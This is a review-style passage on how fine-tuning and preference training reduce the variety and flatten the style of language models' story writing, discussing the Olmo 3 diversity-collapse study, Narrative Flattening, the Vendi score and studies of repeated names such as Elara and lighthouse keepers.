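Researchers have mostly not measured whether adding new genres weakens old ones. Models trained only on the Chinese writing examples did worse than models trained on general data. Dong and colleagues countered this kind of narrowing by mixing in data for other skills. Chang and colleagues didn't test mathematics or code and gave no separate score for stories, so their models could have become worse at any of these without the tests showing it.

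In preference training, a reward model that works for one genre can fail at another. *Beyond Correctness* reports that one reward model agreed with human preferences on 61.5% of role-playing pairs but only 18.2% of Chinese poetry pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Using this reward model to train a language model on Chinese poetry prompts would teach the language model to write the poems people like less.

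### Wider genres, narrower style

Qwen3-235B wrote every response in the Multi-Genre Collection, and the human stories from Reddit only inspired the prompts. A model trained on this data can learn how a podcast script differs from a rap verse, but only as Qwen3-235B writes them.

*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) shows how strongly a model takes on the style of its training responses. A classifier could tell two fine-tuned models apart 96.5% of the time. When their base models were instead trained on the same ChatGPT dialogues, accuracy fell to 59.8%, not far above chance. When two copies of one Qwen base model were trained on responses from different chat models, the classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time.

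The borrowed style is also likely to be narrow. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compares stories that humans and models wrote from the same Reddit prompts and finds that the model stories are more alike, especially those by a single model. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (2023) finds that variety in words and sentence structure fell over six rounds of training models on their predecessors' output. The Multi-Genre Collection involves only one such round, so any loss should be smaller.

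One example that Chang and colleagues present as a success of their method illustrates the problem. Asked for metal lyrics about a young wizard corrupted by power, the original Llama model wrote generic verses without a title. The fine-tuned model added a title, timestamps, named spells, a world called Aethel and a character called Elara. The format is better and the details are more specific, but chatbots are notorious for naming characters Elara.

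The rising variety scores do not rule out a narrower style, because they measure differences in meaning and function. A lyric and a game design count as different even if both use the same names and kind of sentence. Detecting a narrower style would have required comparing many texts within one genre before and after training.

Human responses avoid a single model's style, but they don't guarantee natural prose. COIG-Writer reports that the copy of Qwen2.5 trained only on the 1,665 human texts wrote well-organised stories in stilted language. Its prose became more natural only when the training data also included thousands of general examples, many of them written by other models.

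## Three training paths from one base model: Olmo 3

To tell whether fine-tuning has made a model's texts more alike, researchers need to compare many responses to the same prompts from before and after training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) made this comparison for every stage of Olmo 3's post-training. They could measure when variety was lost, as well as how much, because the Allen Institute for AI releases a copy of the model after each stage.

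### The paths and the test

All three paths start from the same base model, which has 7 billion parameters.

The Think path produces the reasoning variant. Its SFT examples contain reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its answer. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 generated the traces and answers. The next stages are DPO on about 200,000 preference pairs and then reinforcement learning.

The Instruct path produces the chat variant. It has the same three stages, but its 2.2 million SFT examples contain no reasoning traces. Their responses come from several sources, including OpenAI's GPT models. The DPO stage uses about 260,000 pairs.

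The RL-Zero path applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT or DPO. Its six versions use rewards for mathematics, code, formal instructions or general tasks.

Karouzos and colleagues tested these models on 15 tasks, including summarization, coding, mathematics, contested questions of value, and story writing with prompts from WritingPrompts. For most tasks they used 500 prompts and sampled 16 responses to each. They deleted the reasoning traces before measuring anything, so the results cover only the final answers.

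### The Vendi score

Their main measure of output diversity is the average distance between the embeddings of the responses. A reader can't tell from a distance of 0.2 how many different stories to expect, so the team also used the Vendi Score (Friedman and Dieng, 2022), which estimates the effective number of distinct items in a set. Ecologists use a similar formula to count the effective number of species in a population.

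For n responses, the calculation starts from an n × n table of similarities, in which each response has a similarity of 1 with itself. After every entry is divided by n, the table has n eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which are never negative and sum to 1. They are large when a few shared patterns account for most of the table, and small and equal when the responses have nothing in common. Then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

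If all n responses are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0, and the score is 1. If every pair has a similarity of zero, each eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. With 16 responses, the score therefore ranges from 1 to 16.

In the invented example of plain and literary stories, if stories in the same style are identical and stories in different styles have a similarity of zero, the eigenvalues are the shares of the two styles. The base model, with shares of 60% and 40%, has a score of 1.96, or almost two styles. The score falls to 1.22 after SFT and 1.04 after preference training.

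The Vendi score is more informative than average distance when there are many kinds of text. If a model goes from writing four equally common, unrelated kinds to eight, its Vendi score doubles, but the average distance rises only from about 0.75 to 0.88. Like average distance, the Vendi score should be used with a measure of quality, as Friedman and Dieng advise.

### Where each path lost variety

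The table gives the change in average distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| Path | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think path loses diversity almost entirely during SFT, whereas the Instruct path continues to lose a good deal during DPO. Both end with a little over a third of the base model's diversity. Karouzos and colleagues infer that data composition determines when and how sharply diversity falls, but not how low it ends up.

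They suggest that two related teacher models give similar answers, so SFT on those answers leaves the model with a narrow range of responses and DPO with little variety to remove. They also suggest DPO has less effect on such a model because the chosen and rejected responses are both close to what it already writes. They did not test this, and it is doubtful for Olmo 3, where many pairs contrast a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model.

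The averages combine very different tasks, so the stories alone are a better guide to writing. On school mathematics, DPO increased the variety of the Instruct model's answers by 21 points, and reinforcement learning then reduced it by 37. On predicting a program's output, SFT reduced variety by only 9 points, and DPO reduced it by 63.

### Better stories, and more alike

For stories, GPT-4.1-mini judged each model's text against the base model's, with the order swapped to offset position bias. The wording score compares the number of distinct sequences of one to five words across the 16 responses with the number expected for texts of that length.

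| Model | Average distance | Vendi score | Wording score | Wins against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.540 | 6.9 | 0.23 | n/a |
| Think, after SFT | 0.240 | 2.9 | 0.73 | 96.8% |
| Think, after DPO | 0.205 | 2.6 | 0.83 | 98.0% |
| Think, finished | 0.199 | 2.6 | 0.80 | 97.3% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 0.276 | 3.2 | 0.72 | 93.1% |
| Instruct, after DPO | 0.225 | 2.8 | 0.80 | 96.9% |
| Instruct, finished | 0.202 | 2.6 | 0.79 | 97.3% |
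| RL-Zero, six versions | 0.523–0.546 | 6.7–7.0 | 0.29–0.40 | 49–55% |

The contrast between the two supervised paths nearly disappears here. SFT leaves the Think model with 56% less diversity than the base model and the Instruct model with 49% less. DPO removes another 6 percentage points from the Think model and 9 from the Instruct model. Its larger effect on the Instruct model comes mostly from summaries, mathematics and questions about code.

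The finished models' stories are probably spread fairly evenly around a common core, with any two sharing a good deal, rather than being near-copies of two or three stories. With an average distance of 0.2, 16 stories that were all equally far apart would have a Vendi score of about 2.7, close to the actual 2.6. If they fell into two unrelated groups of near-copies, the score would be about 1.4. The Vendi score and average distance don't show what the stories share, such as a style or a favourite setting.

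The stories also improved greatly, at least as the judge scored them. The SFT versions already won over 93% of comparisons with the base model, which leaves little room to detect improvement from the later stages. Comparing the SFT and finished versions directly would have shown whether the last bit of lost variety came with better stories.

It is also unclear how much of the lost variety was worth having. A base model may respond to a story prompt with forum comments or another prompt, and such failures make its responses more varied. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues could separate the removal of errors from a real narrowing among correct answers. When they counted only correct responses, 83% of the loss remained on formal instructions, 57–64% on mathematics, and under 10% on one of the coding tests. They could not do this for stories, which have no correct answers.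 If human readers removed the failed stories, measuring the variety of the rest would show how far the competent ones had converged.

RL-Zero kept its variety but won only about half its comparisons, as would be expected if its stories had hardly changed. None of its rewards was designed for fiction. The version trained on mathematics won 49.9%, so it did not show the improvement in creative writing that Bhaskar and colleagues found in SimpleRL-Zoo, a Qwen model trained the same way. RL-Zero is therefore only weak evidence that reinforcement learning improves stories while preserving their variety.

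### More varied words, more similar meanings

The distance between stories fell by almost two thirds, while the wording score more than tripled. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that post-trained models express much the same content in varied vocabulary and phrasing. For example, sixteen stories might each have a widow find a letter and forgive her brother, without sharing a sentence.

Part of the increase may arise because the finished models repeat themselves less within each story, besides wording their stories differently from one another. The wording score pools all 16 responses, so it also falls when a single response repeats itself. Base models are prone to getting stuck in loops, especially at a low temperature, the setting that controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. The team sampled at a temperature of 0.6. At the base model's recommended settings, with a temperature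 of 1.0, its wording score for stories was 0.36 instead of 0.23.

The low temperature does not explain the convergence in meaning. It reduced the base model's story distance only from 0.588 to 0.540, whereas the distance fell to 0.2 after post-training.

A third measure uses a classifier to judge whether sentences from one response imply or contradict those of another, with scores above 1 meaning that contradictions outweigh implications. Scores for stories changed little, from 1.16 for the base model to 1.12 for Think and 1.02 for Instruct. Two stories can contradict each other merely because a character lives in one and dies in the other, so they can score as different and still have much the same plot.

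### Switching off the reasoning

The Think model plans in its reasoning trace before it writes, and similar plans could lead to similar stories. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues supplied an empty trace, so the model began its answer immediately. The average distance between stories rose from 0.199 to 0.245, restoring about 13% of the distance lost in post-training. The Vendi score rose from 2.6 to 2.8, and the win rate against the base model fell from 97.3% to 93.3%. The team suggests that planning may give the stories a common template, but most of the similarity remained without it.

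In the paper's figures, removing the reasoning doubled the distance for summaries of Reddit posts from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. This contradicts the paper's statement that removing the reasoning did not restore diversity on any task. But the summaries also became much worse, beating the reference summaries in only 12.5% of comparisons, down from 38.2% with reasoning. The extra variety probably came mostly from bad summaries, perhaps because an empty reasoning trace is an unfamiliar input for this model.

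Karouzos and colleagues conclude that no change made while the model is generating text can by itself undo the collapse. Their experiment supports only the narrower claim that turning off the reasoning does not undo it. They did not raise the temperature of the finished models or ask them for sixteen different plots. The study therefore measures the loss of variety in default writing and leaves open how much variety the models could still produce with better prompts.

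### Did the data decide?

The Think and Instruct paths use the same sequence of methods on different data, but their differences can't be attributed to the data alone because the paths are not independent. Instruct's SFT stage started from the Think model after its SFT stage, not from the base model. That starting model had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. Instruct's SFT stage recovered 24 percentage points, leaving the 38% loss shown in the table.

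In the Instruct result, further fine-tuning made a narrowed model more varied without restoring its old weights. Some of the lost variety may still have been available in the model, and the new data may also have added some. The team acknowledges that retraining a collapsed model could also have effects that have little to do with how broad the data is. For stories, the model recovered only 12% of the lost variety.

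The recovered variety was not always useful. After its SFT stage, the Think model's summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles beat the reference summaries in 97.2% of comparisons. The Instruct model's second round of SFT made its summaries more varied but cut the win rate to 20.0%. DPO then raised the win rate to 95.4% and reduced the average distance from 0.223 to 0.075, so at least some of the variety it removed on this task came from poor summaries.

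The two datasets differ in other ways besides the breadth of their sources. Instruct's SFT data has no reasoning traces and includes examples of calling software tools. Its preference data adds longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model. Any of these differences could affect how varied the responses are.

Even the difference in breadth is smaller than it seems. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 come from two developers, while the three models that Karouzos and colleagues name as sources for Instruct all come from OpenAI. Ettinger and colleagues replaced older GPT models with GPT-4.1, which would make these sources more uniform still. It is sensible to recommend using several teachers with different training, but this comparison does not show that doing so works. To test it, developers could train copies of one base model on the same prompts and number of examples, varying only how many teachers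 wrote the responses.

In experiments described in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), the source and amount of SFT data also made a large difference to how well models handled unfamiliar tasks. A carefully mixed dataset let SFT generalise better than reinforcement learning, contrary to the common view that reinforcement learning generalises and SFT memorises. The experiments did not test writing, but they give a reason to vary a method's data before crediting or blaming the method.

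### Earlier studies that blamed the method

Researchers already suspected before Olmo 3 that preference training makes models repetitive. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the older form of preference training that uses a separate reward model. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries of each post. RLHF produced better summaries than SFT, but its summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike, which suggests a common style regardless of the input.

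This loss appeared when reinforcement learning changed the weights, and the reward model's preferences did not fully explain it. When the team used the same reward model only to pick the best of 16 SFT summaries, the chosen summaries varied at least as much from post to post as ordinary SFT output.

A stronger KL penalty lowered the variety of summaries for a given post even further. In theory, a strong enough penalty would keep the model the same as its SFT version, with all of that version's variety, so this result may depend on the range of penalties the team tried.

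Kirk and colleagues did not compare either model with the base model, so their study cannot show how much variety SFT had already removed. They saw no meaningful difference between the methods on general instructions, possibly because their measures suited short texts better. Their SFT data, about 120,000 posts with human-written summaries, came from a far broader range of writers than two teacher models. If narrow SFT data removes a model's variety early, as Karouzos and colleagues propose, such broad data would leave more variety for RLHF to remove. The two studies' results are therefore compatible, although Kirk and colleagues varied the method and not the data.

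*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also separates the effects by training stage, reporting that SFT and reward-based training have different effects on the diversity of the model's next-token predictions and the diversity of its finished outputs.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base model Llama 3.1 with four post-trained versions of it, three of them from successive stages of a recipe called Tulu. When asked for a random number from 0 to 10, the post-trained models strongly favoured 7, while the base model chose much more evenly. The version with SFT alone was usually the least predictable of the four post-trained versions. In a game of hide-and-seek, however, SFT did more harm than the stages after it. The larger model's wins minus losses, in percentage points, fell from 51 to 6 after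 SFT and then to −30 after DPO.

They also asked the 70-billion-parameter models for four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. For each topic, crowd workers compared pairs from a set of 15 poems, five by the base model and five by each of two fully post-trained models. The workers judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference separately. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics. If the three models were equally original, this would happen about one time in 81. The base model never wrote the most pleasant poem, and it wrote the preferred one on one topic.

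The contests involved few poems and did not include a version with SFT alone, so they cannot show which stage made the poems less original. But the raters' judgments suggest how preference training could reduce originality. Across the poems, preference correlated positively with pleasantness (0.34) and hardly at all with originality (−0.08). If developers turned such judgments into preference pairs, the pairs would favour pleasant poems but not original ones, and DPO would narrow the model's writing in that direction.

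## Continuing published stories before and after alignment

Published stories provide a standard for how varied fiction usually is, which a comparison among a model's own stories lacks. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had Olmo models continue published stories from their openings and compared the results with the original text. The finished model's continuations were more even and had less conflict than the originals, and their style was nearly the same for literary and amateur fiction.

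### The stories and the task

Most of the stories (3,023) appeared in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019, and all were under 5,000 words. Another 230 came from Tell Me A Story, a collection by 28 recruited writers who worked from prompts in workshops and revised each story until the workshop leader approved it. The remaining 100 came from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish without review.

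The team cut each story after 40%, 60%, 80% and 90% of its sentences. Four versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model (the base model and the Instruct versions after SFT, DPO and RLVR) each wrote five continuations from every cut. The team also instructed the post-trained versions to finish the story at about its original length and keep its tone, style and narrative voice.

For a typical *New Yorker* story, even the earliest cut gave the model about 1,000 words of the author's prose and an explicit request to imitate it, so the experiment tests more than the model's default writing.

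### Measuring flatness

Li and colleagues measured topic, emotion and style sentence by sentence. For topic, the distance between the embeddings of neighbouring sentences gave the size of each topic jump. Then

unevenness = standard deviation of the jumps / average jump

If every jump is the same size, the unevenness is zero. If the jumps alternate between 0.9 and 1.3, the unevenness is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18. A writer who stays on one subject and then changes it abruptly scores higher than one who moves on at a steady pace.

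A classifier gave each sentence one of 28 emotion labels. The team counted anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust as conflict, and grouped surprise with curiosity, confusion and realisation.

For style, they used an embedding model that its developers had trained to ignore content. Averaging the sentence vectors of a continuation gives one point per text, and the variance of these points shows how much style differs from story to story. A second measure compares the model's sentences with the authors':

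style distance = average similarity among the authors' sentences + average similarity among the model's − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

It is close to zero when the two groups have the same mix of styles.

The results for *The New Yorker* were as follows.

| Measure | Authors | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of topic jumps | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
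| Shortfall from authors | n/a | 8% | 15% | 22% | 22% |
| Conflict, share of sentences | 20.0% | 46.7% | 10.6% | 8.4% | 7.7% |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0% | 32.5% | 26.0% | 13.6% | 13.0% |
| Neutral | 28.7% | 13.2% | 35.0% | 43.1% | 45.1% |
| Style variance, authors = 1 | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Style distance from authors | n/a | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

SFT removed most of the conflict from the stories, and DPO removed most of the surprise. Reinforcement learning, the last stage, changed little. The finished model's stories still contained emotion, with sadness and warmth near the authors' levels and fear slightly more common.

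The finished model's continuations were less uneven because its jumps varied less in size. Its average jump was slightly longer than the authors' (1.167 against 1.133). When the team shuffled the sentences of each continuation, the authors' unevenness fell by 0.023 and the finished model's by only 0.005. Most of the gap in unevenness therefore came from how the authors had ordered their sentences.

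In one pair of continuations, the author interrupted a happily floating snorkeller with the boat's lunch bell and ended the outing, while the finished model kept the snorkeller in the water and built suspense around a shadow on the sand. In another, the author skipped from a night in the pub to election day without a transition, while the model stayed in the same conversation. Li and colleagues picked these pairs for their large differences, so they are not typical. But Russell and colleagues found a similar contrast across 61,608 human and machine stories. The machine stories kept more strictly to chronological order, resolved chains of cause and effect more neatly and stated their themes more openly.

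### One style for three kinds of fiction

The result that bears most directly on coverage comes from comparing the three collections.

| Collection | Conflict and surprise, authors | Conflict and surprise, finished model | Style distance, base | Style distance, finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 41.0% | 20.7% | 0.245 | 0.516 |
| Tell Me A Story | 26.5% | 19.5% | 0.088 | 0.018 |
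| StoryStar | 23.2% | 17.3% | 0.024 | 0.018 |

The published story collections differed from one another by up to 17.8 percentage points in conflict and surprise, but the model's continuations of them differed by at most 3.3. The largest style distance between any two collections fell from 0.61 for the published stories to 0.01 for the finished model's continuations. A reader would find it hard to tell from style alone whether the model was continuing a story from *The New Yorker* or from StoryStar.

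That common style is close to ordinary fiction, so literary fiction lost the most in emotion and style. For the workshop stories, post-training brought the model's style closer to the authors'. The unevenness of topic jumps is an exception, as it fell about as much for StoryStar as for *The New Yorker*.

Training data with plenty of conventional prose and little literary fiction could produce this result, as could raters who prefer conventional stories, much as West and Potts's raters preferred pleasant poems to original ones. Li and colleagues did not vary the training data or examine it closely enough to tell these explanations apart. Researchers could test them directly by adding literary fiction to the SFT data of one copy of the model, adding the same amount of ordinary fiction to another, and repeating the experiment.

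Other genres show a similar loss of contrast. Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, gave six models 500-word openings of texts ranging from academic articles to television scripts, and asked for 500 more words in the same style. The instruction-tuned models wrote dense, noun-heavy prose even when continuing informal speech. GPT-4o used present participial clauses, as in "she left, closing the door", at 5.3 times the human rate. It also used "tapestry" in 23% of its texts, whatever the genre. The base versions of Llama 3 stayed much closer to human grammar and vocabulary.

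### The editing objection

An editor also cuts melodrama, smooths erratic jumps and makes the style consistent. Perhaps post-training does the same for a base model that writes with too much conflict and in too many styles. Li and colleagues raise this objection and give two replies.

They first argue that the finished model overshoots, ending up further from the original authors' emotional balance than the base model was, but in the opposite direction. Their figures support this only for neutral sentences, and only narrowly. The base model was 15.5 points below the authors, and the finished model was 16.4 points above. For conflict, the finished model was closer to the authors, at 12.3 points below them compared with the base model's 26.7 points above. The finished model was also closer for surprise.

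Their other reply is that professional editing produced the stories in *The New Yorker*, and post-training moved the model's style away from them. This is more persuasive, since the style distance doubled. However, the magazine also selects its stories, so they reflect its taste and its writers' talent as well. The workshop stories had also been revised after feedback, and the model moved towards those. The objection is therefore somewhat persuasive for ordinary fiction, but it does not explain why the model should make literary fiction more ordinary.

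### What the prompt explains

The base model received only the story, while the later versions also received the instruction, so the step from base to SFT changed both the weights and the prompt. To separate the two effects, the team gave the base model the same instruction as plain text. These figures are for *The New Yorker* and were recalculated on matched stories, so they differ somewhat from those above.

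| Version | Unevenness | Conflict and surprise | Style variance, authors = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 0.101 | 41.0% | 1 |
| Base, story only | 0.093 | 79.0% | 3.02 |
| Base, with instruction | 0.100 | 68.9% | 0.70 |
| After SFT | 0.086 | 36.5% | 0.52 |
| Finished | 0.079 | 20.7% | 0.37 |

Giving the base model the instruction caused most of the fall in style variance, and post-training then roughly halved the remaining variance. The instruction had the opposite effect on topic jumps, bringing the base model almost level with the authors, so it can't explain why the later versions were more even.

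Some of the base model's variety probably came from failed continuations. Its continuations of *New Yorker* stories averaged 12 sentences of about 41 words, compared with the human authors' 56 sentences of about 16 words. This suggests that some were badly punctuated or broken. The team sampled at a temperature of 1.2, at which base models easily become incoherent. When the team measured style using the same number of sentences from each text, the base model's variance dropped from 6 times the human authors' to 2.5 times.

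The base model's high level of conflict also appears only in its continuations of *New Yorker* stories. Li and colleagues suspect that web text contains too many emotional genres, but the same model wrote about as much conflict as the stories' authors when it continued the workshop and StoryStar stories. Comparing the finished model with the authors is therefore safer than comparing it with the base model.

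The emotion classifier is a less reliable measure than the embeddings. It agreed with GPT-5.5's labels on 65.9% of test sentences and missed almost half of the sentences GPT-5.5 labelled as conflict. Li and colleagues argue that such errors can only shrink the measured gap between people and models. That holds if the classifier errs equally often on human and model writing, but they tested it on literary prose that included none of the models' continuations.

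The loss of stylistic variety also appears without the embedding model. Measured by simple features such as comma rate and average word length, the finished model varied less from story to story than the authors did, though its variance fell only to 0.73 of theirs.

### Other models

Li and colleagues repeated the test with base and instruction-tuned versions of three other models. The first three columns of figures give the share of conflict and surprise in continuations of *New Yorker* stories. The last two give the difference between the highest and lowest of the three collections, in percentage points. The figures for the stories' original authors vary because the team used whichever stories were available for each model.

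| Model | Authors | Base | Instruction-tuned | Range, authors | Range, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 32B | 41.0% | 79.2% | 20.7% | 17.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 41.0% | 67.6% | 38.9% | 18.4 | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.2% | 68.4% | 35.3% | 14.6 | 20.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.1% | 55.1% | 32.8% | 10.5 | 7.9 |

Post-training made every model's writing less emotional, but the three models other than Olmo ended close to the authors' level instead of falling below it. For emotion, the editing explanation therefore fits them better than it fits Olmo. Post-training also reduced the differences between genres less in these models than in Olmo. The tuned Llama model's writing varied more between collections than the authors' did, because it wrote far more conflict and surprise than they had when continuing ordinary fiction.

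Results on the other measures were also mixed. Topic jumps became more even in all three families, though Gemma's unevenness on *The New Yorker* stories barely changed, from 0.096 to 0.095. On the same stories, Gemma's style variance fell from 0.47 to 0.09 times the authors' variance, while Llama's rose slightly. There is therefore strong evidence that Olmo writes all three kinds of fiction in nearly the same way after alignment, but much weaker evidence for the other two families.

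The narrowing also doesn't always happen at the same stage. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) measures how easily another model can predict stories written at each stage. Stories from Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral, became 24.9% less surprising after SFT, and DPO did not reduce this further. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that SFT narrowed the range of likely next words in stories more than DPO did for the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 (42.3% against 20.5%), but DPO narrowed it more for the 13-billion-parameter version (25.6% against 14.9%).

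### An early warning from GPT-3.5

Researchers had noticed a similar uniformity before they could compare every stage of training. In *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration*, Hamilton (2024) asked three OpenAI models for 4,374 stories by different imagined authors. The prompts described the author's education, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation, and specified an audience and a type of story, such as a folktale. If a model can write as different authors, changing these details should affect how it tells the story.

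Hamilton then used a program that groups texts by shared vocabulary. Most stories by the two older models didn't fit any clear group. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the newest, reused the same material, including names, whichever author the prompt described. Hamilton concluded that the model was close to losing the ability to write as anyone but itself, and suspected that too much alignment was the cause.

The evidence for that cause is weak. All three models had already received instruction training, so the study included no base model. OpenAI had also changed more between them than the amount of alignment. Shared vocabulary reflects subject matter more than voice, since a model could write every story about a village and still narrate them differently.

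*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) later compared two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on the same task of continuing human texts. The style of fiction changed between the completion version and the chat version, while the style of journalism and academic writing changed little. OpenAI had trained both versions on human feedback, so this comparison also lacks a true base model.

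Their wider results are more encouraging because some models, mostly base models, imitated human style closely. Writing by the base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters differed from the original texts about as much as the two halves of those texts differed from each other. Changing GPT-3.5's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the user's text, also changed its style considerably. Hamilton's prompts show how GPT-3.5 responded to descriptions of an author, but other prompts might therefore have produced more voices.

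### Whether readers would notice

Li and colleagues did not ask anyone to read the continuations, and they make no claim about quality. Some readers might find a calmer, more even story boring, while others might like it.

The nearest evidence comes from *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026), which also used *The New Yorker* and Tell Me A Story. Sui measured how surprising each writer's next sentence was to a model, compared with the sentence the model would have written. The writers' sentences were two to four times as surprising. A model's own sentences are naturally easier for it to predict, but instruction tuning usually widened the gap. The ratio rose from 2.15 to 2.99 for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, but hardly changed for Llama 3.1 8B.

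Sui then scored the passages with a model trained on experts' preferences between pieces of writing. More surprising passages tended to score higher, but the correlations were only about 0.07 for human text and 0.11 for machine text. Unpredictability explains very little of the variation in scores, so making a model less predictable would not by itself make its stories much better.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes training Qwen3.5-27B on 2,290 story continuations, with rewards based on written criteria. In a blind comparison, the researchers preferred the trained model's continuation to the original model's in 19 of 20 cases. They were judging their own system, though, and the comparison did not measure how much the trained model's style varied from story to story.

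## Why models keep writing about lighthouse keepers

When Li and colleagues asked Olmo to continue published stories, they gave it at least 40% of each story. A request such as "Write a story" gives a model almost no guidance, and models then reuse the same characters and settings. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories written in response to such requests and searched Olmo 3's training data for the source of the repetition.

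### The same few words in 20,000 stories

Hamilton and Mimno sent five versions of the request, 1,000 times each, to each of four models: the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think and three smaller commercial models, GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They had another model list the names, jobs and settings in the stories, then used a statistical procedure to pick out the 11 most common words.

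At least one of these words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2%, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. The other words were the names Mara and Elara and six more jobs, including clockmaker and librarian. More than half of Claude's stories had the same title, "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

The pooled figures hide large differences between the models. The table gives occurrences per million words.

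| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | Olmo 3 Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 1 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

The name Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in Olmo's, while Claude rarely uses any of the three. All four models write about lighthouses. The differences between models limit what a search of the training data can show, because only Olmo's data is public, and it is a better guide to Olmo's habits than to Gemini's.

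### Searching the training data

Hamilton and Mimno checked whether the words are just common in fiction by looking for them in 2,700 English novels published between 2007 and 2021, the fiction in Olmo 3's pretraining data, and the stories in its post-training data. These figures are also per million words.

| Word | Novels | Pretraining fiction | Post-training stories | Olmo 3 Think's own stories |
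|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 | 893 |
| Elara | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 | 6,626 |
| lighthouse | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 | 1,959 |

Amateur writers don't share the habit either. Of 272,600 human stories from the Reddit forum WritingPrompts, 235 mention a lighthouse.

The name Elara is 90 times as common in the post-training stories as in the pretraining fiction. Other models wrote the answers in Olmo 3 Think's SFT data, so Olmo may have picked up the name from them. That explanation works less well for lighthouses. They are only about twice as common in the post-training stories as in the pretraining fiction, but Olmo mentions them almost 200 times as often as its post-training stories do.

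Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in the post-training data, and only 3,053 of them contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

These figures complicate the idea that a model writes what its fine-tuning data contains, in roughly the same proportions. Olmo's SFT data included plenty of other stories. Three quarters of the post-training stories came from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, or from datasets based on it. They included fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, as well as crude humour and adult material. Yet Olmo still writes about Elara and lighthouses when asked for a story.

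Coverage might still explain the lighthouses if it is measured separately for each kind of prompt. SFT teaches a model what to write in response to a particular prompt, but Hamilton and Mimno counted stories regardless of the prompt. An example in which a user asks for cartoon fan fiction and gets it teaches the model little about how to answer a user who doesn't specify a kind of story. Suppose that only 200 of the 68,674 SFT stories answered a bare "Write a story", and half of those featured a lighthouse. These examples would put lighthouses in only about 0.15% of all the SFT stories, but a model that learned from them would put one in half the stories it wrote for that prompt. Counting the words separately for plain requests would show whether anything like this happened.

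### What the preference data can explain

According to the paper's abstract, the words are found in the preference data. The body shows that they are more common there than in the SFT data, but this is weak evidence that preference training caused the habit.

Hamilton and Mimno counted words only in the chosen responses of the DPO pairs. If lighthouses are just as common in the rejected responses, the pairs don't train the model to write about them more often.

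The figure for reinforcement learning is even harder to interpret. Nearly all the stories behind it appear to come from one dataset of prompts with formal constraints, where 20.4% of 1,650 stories contain one of the words. In the general mix used at the same stage, the share is 1.9%. Mentioning a lighthouse doesn't help a response meet formal constraints, and at this stage the model learns from its own responses, not from stored stories.

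Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain Olmo without the lighthouse stories, which would have been the most direct test. A test that needs less compute would be to send "Write a story" to the copies of Olmo released after each training stage and see when lighthouses start to appear in the stories.

### A taste for the familiar

If the stories in the data don't explain the repetition by their numbers, raters' preferences might. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to process, so they mark it as better even when the alternative is just as good. They call this typicality bias and write the reward as

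reward(x, y) = true quality(x, y) + α log P_ref(y | x)

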